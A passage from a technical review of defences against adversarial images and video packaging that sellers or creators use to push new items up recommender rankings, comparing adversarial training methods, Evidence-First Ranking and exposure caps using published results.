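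A cold item remains exposed, and the freeze can help the attacker. If an adversarial photograph attracts the first clicks, the rule keeps it in place while the item builds up a history. The owner therefore needs to be able to replace a frozen image, and has good reason to review the item when the image is frozen, because by then there are at least a few interactions to compare with what the ranker predicted from the content.

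Choosing when the freeze should begin is also difficult. If it starts at the first click, an honest seller has almost no time to notice a mistake. If it starts after 50 interactions, it will miss most items in a catalogue like those in Liu and Larson's data, where items average about two interactions. A merchant can also delete a listing and upload it again with a new photograph. This makes the item cold again, and the seller loses its interaction history, which matters for a popular product but not for an unnoticed one.

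An owner could reduce the burden on honest merchants by freezing only the copy that the ranker reads. A merchant could then show shoppers new packaging without affecting the item's rank. But the two versions would have to show the same product, or a merchant could earn a good rank with one photograph and sell something else with another.

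## Limiting how far an item's own content can raise it

An owner who can't recognise every adversarial item at upload can change the ranker so that an item's content affects its score less. One approach is to train the recommender on manipulated content so that it learns to resist manipulation. Another is to design the scoring formula so that whatever a supplier uploads can add no more than a fixed amount to an item's score.

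### Training on manipulated features

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples to the ordinary ones that recommenders such as VBPR learn from. Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, proposed a version for VBPR called Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), which Liu and Larson described in 2021 as the dominant approach. AMR simplifies VBPR's score to

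s(u, i) = p_u · (q_i + E c_i)

where p_u is the user's embedding, q_i is the item's embedding learned from interactions, c_i is the encoder's output for the image, and E is the same table of weights as in VBPR. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a user u, an item i that the user interacted with, and an item j that the user did not.
2. Find the small changes Δ_i and Δ_j to the two images' features that do most to lower i's score and raise j's.
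3. Compute the altered scores, which for i is s′(u, i) = p_u · (q_i + E(c_i + Δ_i)).
4. Adjust the model to reduce its error on the ordinary and altered scores together:

loss = −ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)) − λ ln σ(s′(u, i) − s′(u, j))

The first term is VBPR's usual loss, the second is the same loss on the altered features, and λ sets how much the second one counts. (A further term discourages large parameters.)

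Suppose the user at (2, 1) bought item A, whose image features are (0.6, 0.2), but not item B, at (0.3, 0.5). If the scores depend only on these features, A scores 1.4, B scores 1.1, and the usual loss is 0.55. The worst changes of length 0.1 to each item's features lower A to 1.18 and raise B to 1.32, which puts B first and gives a loss of 0.77. With λ set to 1, training minimizes the sum of the two losses, here 1.32. It can do this by widening the gap between A and B or by making the scores depend less on image features. For an established item, the model can rely more on q_i instead, but a cold item has no useful q_i.

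Tang and colleagues perturb the features instead of the pixels because perturbing pixels would mean retraining the encoder along with the recommender, which is slow and likely to overfit when most users have few interactions. They point out that a tiny change to the pixels could affect the score either because it moves the features a long way or because the score is too sensitive to small movements of the features. AMR leaves the encoder unchanged, so it can correct only the second problem.

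Early evidence suggested that such training protects only against the attack it prepares for. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) notes that a related method, which perturbs a recommender's embeddings, reduced the effect of single-step perturbations on accuracy by up to 88%. According to Deldjoo and colleagues, that method was ineffective against multi-step perturbations. The insider attack, which uses the recommender's own embeddings and encoder, takes ten steps.

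### AMR against product photographs

Liu and Larson trained AMR on their two data sets and repeated their attacks.

| HR@5 | VBPR, Amazon | AMR, Amazon | VBPR, Tradesy | AMR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold items, ordinary photographs | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| Cold items, insider attack | 0.2678 | 0.7476 | 0.0783 | 0.2858 |
| Cold items, expert attack | 0.0150 | 0.0185 | 0.0048 | 0.0039 |
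| Cold items, semantic attack | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.0048 | 0.0047 |
| Held-out items, no attack | 0.0191 | 0.0289 | 0.0241 | 0.0381 |

With AMR on Amazon, the insider attack raised the number of users who had the average cold item in their top five from about 45 to about 25,600, nearly three times its reach with plain VBPR. AMR may not have made the recommender more vulnerable, because the insider's search against VBPR seems to have worked poorly, as the falling scores on Tradesy suggested. But AMR clearly gave no protection against the insider attack. It helped against the semantic attack on Amazon, where the composite images did worse than the ordinary photographs, but made almost no difference to that attack on Tradesy.

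AMR did improve ordinary recommendations. The held-out items, which users had chosen, reached the top five over 50% more often than with VBPR. An owner who judged AMR by its accuracy would have good reason to adopt it, but might wrongly assume that it also made the system secure.

### Perturbing images and text together

*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) extended adversarial training to recommenders that use both images and text. Its method, UAT-MC, treats every item as a possible target because an owner can't know in advance which item an attacker will promote.

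Xian and colleagues also noticed a weakness in how such training imitates an attacker. The users who most influence the best change to an item's image features are mostly different from those who most influence the best change to its text features. The two changes can therefore pull the item in different directions, so the model trains against a weaker attack than it might face. UAT-MC looks for changes that

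maximise L′ + α × cos(Γ_v, Γ_t)

where L′ is the loss on the altered features, and Γ_v and Γ_t are the directions in which changes to the image and text features would increase it fastest. The cosine is highest when the two directions agree. The model then learns to reduce its loss on the ordinary and altered features, as in AMR.

Xian and colleagues tested the method by attacking 100 items in each of three Amazon data sets, choosing items that had five interactions each. On sports goods with VBPR, a ten-step attack raised the number of users with the average attacked item in their top 50 from about 9 to about 2,580. After UAT-MC, the same attack left it at about 9. The protection was weaker on baby products, where the attack still raised the share of users with the average attacked item in their top 50 from 0.62% to 1.54%, compared with 4.11% for undefended VBPR. Across the data sets and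 models, ranking quality on ordinary items fell by 6% to 16%.

The term that aligns the two directions lowered the share of users reached from 0.31% to 0.04% on clothing with VBPR. But it made practically no difference on baby products with MMGCN, which represents users and items as a graph.

These attackers altered the features directly, and Xian and colleagues tested changes of up to 10% of a feature vector's length, the same limit as in training. A supplier who writes a caption across a cover isn't bound by that limit. Wang and colleagues found that real edits to a video's packaging shift its features much further than the shifts a model can be trained on without losing too much accuracy.

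### Training on real edits

Wang and colleagues designed another defence, strategic training, to avoid this mismatch. It uses finished edits from REAP, their attack on packaging. They prepared 12 edits for each of 8,000 pairs of an established video and an unrelated audience. After every three passes through the training data, the current model picks the edit from each set that would raise the video most. Training then reduces

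loss = L + λ₁ × |average change in score after the edit| + λ₂ × (shortfall in response to new footage)

where L is the ordinary recommendation loss. The bars around the second term mean that the model pays for lowering an edited video's score as well as for raising it, which keeps it from learning to punish every visible edit. For the third term, Wang and colleagues replace half of a video's footage with footage from a video that is popular with the audience. The model pays a penalty if the score does not rise by a set margin, so it can't meet the second term simply by ignoring all changes.

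### What robustness cost in recommendation quality

Wang and colleagues compared these defences on a model that uses SigLIP and reads both the packaging and the frames. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which gives a list a score of 1/log₂(r + 1) if the video the user chose next is at rank r within the first ten places, and 0 otherwise. First place therefore scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. They also measured Recall@100, the share of cases in which a cold video that a user chose appears among that user's top 100.

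| | Attack gain, in percentile points | Reach before and after | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, cold videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% | 0.0475 | 0.1133 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% | 0.0304 (−36%) | 0.1485 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% | 0.0413 (−13%) | 0.1418 |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% | 0.0409 (−14%) | 0.1135 |
| Frames only | 0.0 | 2.9% → 2.9% | 0.0210 (−56%) | 0.1697 |

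AMR nearly eliminated the gain but reduced ranking quality by 36%, which few owners would accept. UAT-MC and strategic training reduced ranking quality much less but left more than half of the gain. They look better when measured by reach, because the attacked videos entered the top 500 for 3.4% to 3.7% of the target audience instead of 12.8%. An owner who cares mainly about which items get near the top might therefore find them more useful than the average gain suggests.

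Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that reads the packaging can resist manipulation only by becoming a worse recommender, but their results for the hybrid model, which adds learned embeddings for established videos, don't fit this well. Strategic training reduced the gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points, while NDCG@10 fell by only about 1% and recall for cold videos by about 5%. An owner with plenty of interaction data may therefore get much of the protection with little loss in recommendation quality, although they don't report how this model handles unfamiliar edits.

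### Why the two studies of AMR disagree

AMR failed against Liu and Larson's insider attack but almost stopped Wang and colleagues' attack. The two studies differed in how AMR was trained, how it was attacked and what information the recommender had about cold items.

| | Liu and Larson | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training perturbs | The model's parameters | Features of the cover, the title and the text on the cover |
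| What the attacker changes | Pixels, with full knowledge of the model | Visible packaging, with feedback on rank |
| What the ranker has for a cold item | The supplier's photograph | The packaging and frames from the video |

Liu and Larson's description of AMR differs from the original. They perturb all of the model's parameters, including its embeddings, whereas Tang and colleagues perturb the image features. Training a model to tolerate small errors in its own parameters may do little to prepare it for a manipulated photograph.

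This difference probably isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues, who built the photo-reconstruction system described earlier, tested a version of AMR that perturbs image features, and its recommendations still became much worse when they attacked the pixels. They suggest that the cause may be how AMR perturbs pairs of positive and negative images. Another likely reason is that a pixel attack can change an unprotected encoder's features by much more than the small perturbations used in training.

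The frames probably matter more. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced half of a video's footage with footage popular with the target audience. This raised the video by 9.8 percentile points without a defence and by 24.6 after AMR, about as much as with the model that uses only frames (23.6). AMR seems to have trained the model to rank by the footage and largely ignore the packaging. Liu and Larson's recommender could not shift to other features in this way, because it represented a cold item only by its photograph.

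When Wang and colleagues trained AMR on a model that uses only packaging, the gain fell just slightly, from 32.0 to 30.4 points. Their rule for protecting accuracy limited the perturbations in that test to a length of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the model with frames. The smaller perturbations may explain part of the weaker result. Even so, an owner who has only product photographs has little reason to expect AMR to work as well as it did on video.

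### Unseen edits and honest creators

A defence that learns from examples may fail on edits it was not trained on, so Wang and colleagues attacked the models with keywords and fonts they had left out of training. They also checked how each defence affects honest creators who repeat a video's title on its cover, again measuring this among people who had commented on the video.

| | Gain from unseen edits | Effect of repeating the title |
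|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.9 | −10.3 |
| AMR | 18.9 | −0.9 |
| UAT-MC | 19.5 | −0.6 |
| Strategic training | 10.0 | −6.7 |

AMR and UAT-MC did no better than no defence on the unseen edits. It would be surprising if new words and fonts alone raised AMR's figure from 2.4 to 18.9, since AMR does not train on particular words. Wang and colleagues don't state which versions of the two defences they used in this test. The defences' results are almost the same here and on the model that uses only packaging, but differ widely on the model with frames. The test may therefore have used the weaker versions, in which case it provides little evidence about the version of AMR that nearly stopped the main attack.

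Strategic training kept some of its effect, so the model had learned more than a list of captions. It also reduces the unfairness to the honest creator, who loses 6.7 points from the edit, compared with 10.3 with no defence. The remaining loss could still keep a new video from the people most likely to enjoy it. Under AMR and UAT-MC, the edit makes almost no difference.

Creators make many honest edits besides repeating a title. Wang and colleagues did not test subtitles, ordinary crops or colour correction, which are all common. A recommender system's owner would need to test these before adopting any of the defences, because a creator whose video drops in the rankings cannot tell that a subtitle was the cause.

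### Evidence-First Ranking

The frames-only model was the best of those compared at finding cold videos that people wanted, and packaging edits could not affect it. It ranked established videos poorly, for which packaging helps. Wang and colleagues therefore designed Evidence-First Ranking (EFR) to rank cold videos mainly by their footage, the "body", and leave established ones to the existing model.

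#### How it scores a cold video

EFR takes 16 frames spread evenly over the video. Software finds any text in them and blurs it, so that a creator can't get around the defence by writing the caption into the footage. EFR averages the encoder's output for these frames, weighting each frame by the share of the running time it represents. A small network converts the average into an embedding ẑ_i of length 1. The packaging can then adjust this embedding slightly:

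z_i = ẑ_i + γ × σ × r

Here r is an embedding of the video's packaging (its cover, title and cover text), with a length of at most 1. The number σ, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the packaging matches the video's frames. A gaming caption on a cooking video should get a low σ. The owner chooses γ, which limits how much the packaging can count.

#### The guarantee

The user's embedding h(u) also has length 1, and the score is

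s(u, i) = h(u) · ẑ_i + γ × σ × (h(u) · r)

The dot product of two embeddings whose lengths are at most 1 lies between −1 and 1. Since σ is also at most 1, the packaging can raise or lower the body's score by at most γ. This limit holds for every possible caption, sticker or hashtag. It also holds if an attacker fools the network that sets σ, because the proof covers σ = 1.

If a user is at (0.8, 0.6) and a video's body embedding is (0, 1), the body's score is 0.6. With a γ of 0.02, the final score must lie between 0.58 and 0.62. To reach 0.62, a creator needs packaging with an r of (0.8, 0.6), which adds 0.02 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.02. For another user at (−0.6, 0.8), the same packaging adds 0.02 × (−0.48 + 0.48) = 0. Everyone sees the same cover and title, so a creator can't reach the maximum for all users at once.

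Limiting the score also limits the rank, because the other videos' scores do not depend on this one's packaging. Suppose 3,999 of the 19,738 videos in the catalogue score above 0.60 for the first user, and 2,500 score above 0.62. Without help from its packaging, the video ranks 4,000th, or 20.3% of the way down. No packaging can lift it above 2,501st, or 12.7%, so it can gain at most 7.6 percentile points. If its original packaging had lowered its score to 0.58, it would start further down and could gain more, but it still could not rise above 2,501st.

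#### Merging the two rankings

Users see one list, but the two models' scores are on different scales, so EFR has each model rank the whole catalogue. It then orders the final list by percentile, using the existing model's ranking for established videos and the new model's ranking for cold ones. A cold video 12.7% of the way down the new model's ranking lands next to established videos 12.7% of the way down the existing model's. The established videos stay in the same order relative to each other, and the limit on a cold video's rank still applies in the final list.

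Wang and colleagues also tried merging by scores, after putting each user's scores on a standard scale. Cold videos then filled 46% of the top ten places, although they made up about 5% of the catalogue, and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

#### Results

The table shows the results with cold and established videos in the same list. The guaranteed limit is the average gain that no packaging edit can exceed.

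| | Attack gain | Guaranteed limit | Recall@100, cold videos | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.2 | None | 0.1133 | 0.0469 |
| EFR, γ = 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1637 | 0.0454 |
| EFR, γ = 0.02 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.1699 | 0.0451 |
| EFR, γ = 0.05 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 0.1684 | 0.0452 |
| EFR, γ = 0.1 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 0.1556 | 0.0458 |
| EFR, γ = 0.2 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 0.1408 | 0.0465 |

With a γ of 0.02, EFR cuts the attack's gain by 81%. It raises Recall@100 from 0.1133 to 0.170, so about 6,590 of 38,776 test cases succeed instead of 4,390. NDCG@10 stays within 4% of the undefended system's. No other defence in the comparison limits the attack's gain this much with so little loss of quality.

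The 81% depends on the choice of γ. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 before seeing any results. That value leaves a gain of 17.4 points, so the protection is about the same as with UAT-MC and strategic training, though recommendation quality is still much better. They report every value they tried, so an owner can make the choice openly.

An owner mainly worried about manipulation might prefer a γ of 0, which ignores the packaging of cold videos. Compared with 0, a γ of 0.02 finds about 240 more of the 38,776 wanted videos but gives an attacker 5.4 points. Most of EFR's benefit comes from ranking cold videos by their footage rather than their packaging.

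The protection carried over to other set-ups better than the improvement in quality did. With CLIP on the same data, the gain fell from 33.8 to 6.7 points and recall rose, but NDCG@10 fell by 6%. On ShortVideo, the second data set, EFR reduced the gain from about 31 points to between 5 and 6. Recall for cold videos stayed level with SigLIP but fell by 16% with CLIP. Using footage instead of packaging therefore doesn't always improve recommendations, and an owner has to check this on its own data.

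### What the guarantee leaves open

A creator can still change the footage. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who splices in part of a video that is popular with the target audience. Against a version of the ranker that ignores packaging, replacing 5% of the running time gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. They argue that a ranker should respond when the content really changes, and that detecting stolen footage is a separate problem of provenance. This is reasonable when a creator films something new, but it does not help when someone copies half of a popular video, which may take little more effort than adding a caption.

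Some videos also have little footage to judge. EFR does not use sound, so a slideshow with a voice-over may look much like any other slideshow. Wang and colleagues suggest a larger γ for platforms with many such videos, but this also leaves more room for manipulation.

The guarantee also stops applying once a video is no longer cold. EFR then uses the existing model, which does not limit how much the cover and title can raise the video's score. An edit that had little effect at upload could start to raise the video after the first few comments. Wang and colleagues attacked only cold videos, so they did not measure this. A hybrid model would probably reduce the effect, since an established video gets part of its score from viewers' behaviour.

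The approach is hardest to apply to product photographs. The owner can check a video's cover against the footage, but the seller's photograph of a coat is the only evidence of how the coat looks. A shop could rank by brand, size and material and let the photograph add at most γ to the score. The proof would still hold, but the seller usually supplies those details too. Many coats would also share the same details and so have the same basic score. Their order would then depend on the photographs even if γ were tiny, because a limit on the score restricts the rank only if the other items' scores are spread out. To get the full benefit, the shop would need evidence of its own, such as photographs taken in its warehouse.

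### Other guaranteed limits

A guarantee can be true and still too loose to use. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of strategic training in which the packaging mainly decides how much weight each frame gets. A cap, B, restricts how far it can shift the weights. Frames that fill a share f of the running time can receive at most

e^(2B) f / (e^(2B) f + 1 − f)

of the total weight. With a B of 1, frames that fill 5% of a video can get up to 28% of the weight, and with a B of 2 up to 74%. A creator could therefore splice in a few seconds of popular footage and use the packaging to make them dominate the score.

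In tests, REAP gained 13 to 15 points against this model, but the guaranteed limit was 46 to 50. None of the 25 settings Wang and colleagues tried brought that limit below 36.9. The calculation assumes the worst possible packaging for each user separately, although a creator can publish only one cover and title. It also allows combinations of weights that the model could never produce. EFR's limit also ignores the restriction to one cover and title, but it is only 1.4 to 1.7 times the gain from the strongest attack Wang and colleagues found.

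They also cite earlier methods that certify a recommender against bounded changes to its features or its training data. These guarantees protect against an attacker who makes small perturbations or adds a known number of fake users, but not against a supplier who can write anything on a cover.

### Capping exposure

An owner could also cap how many users see a new item, which none of these limits does, and raise the cap only if those users respond well. Kwai's trial, in which each new video went to 200 selected users, suggests that a platform can manage exposure this way, although the trial's purpose was to help creators.

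With a cap of 1,000 users, the average item in the insider attack on DVBPR would reach 1,000 people instead of about 24,700. If the item were a faulty charger and 1% of those people bought it, there would be about 10 sales instead of 247. The cap would not affect a typical honest cold item, which reached only about 34 users in the same data. But the cap would delay an honest item that many people want, and sellers of seasonal or one-off goods might not be able to wait.

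A dishonest seller could get around a cap by listing the same product many times, so the owner would have to recognise duplicates or apply the cap to each seller. A manipulated item that people like would also pass the test and reach more of them. Neither Liu and Larson nor Wang and colleagues tested caps, so an owner would have to run trials to find the right number and how much it would hold back honest newcomers.
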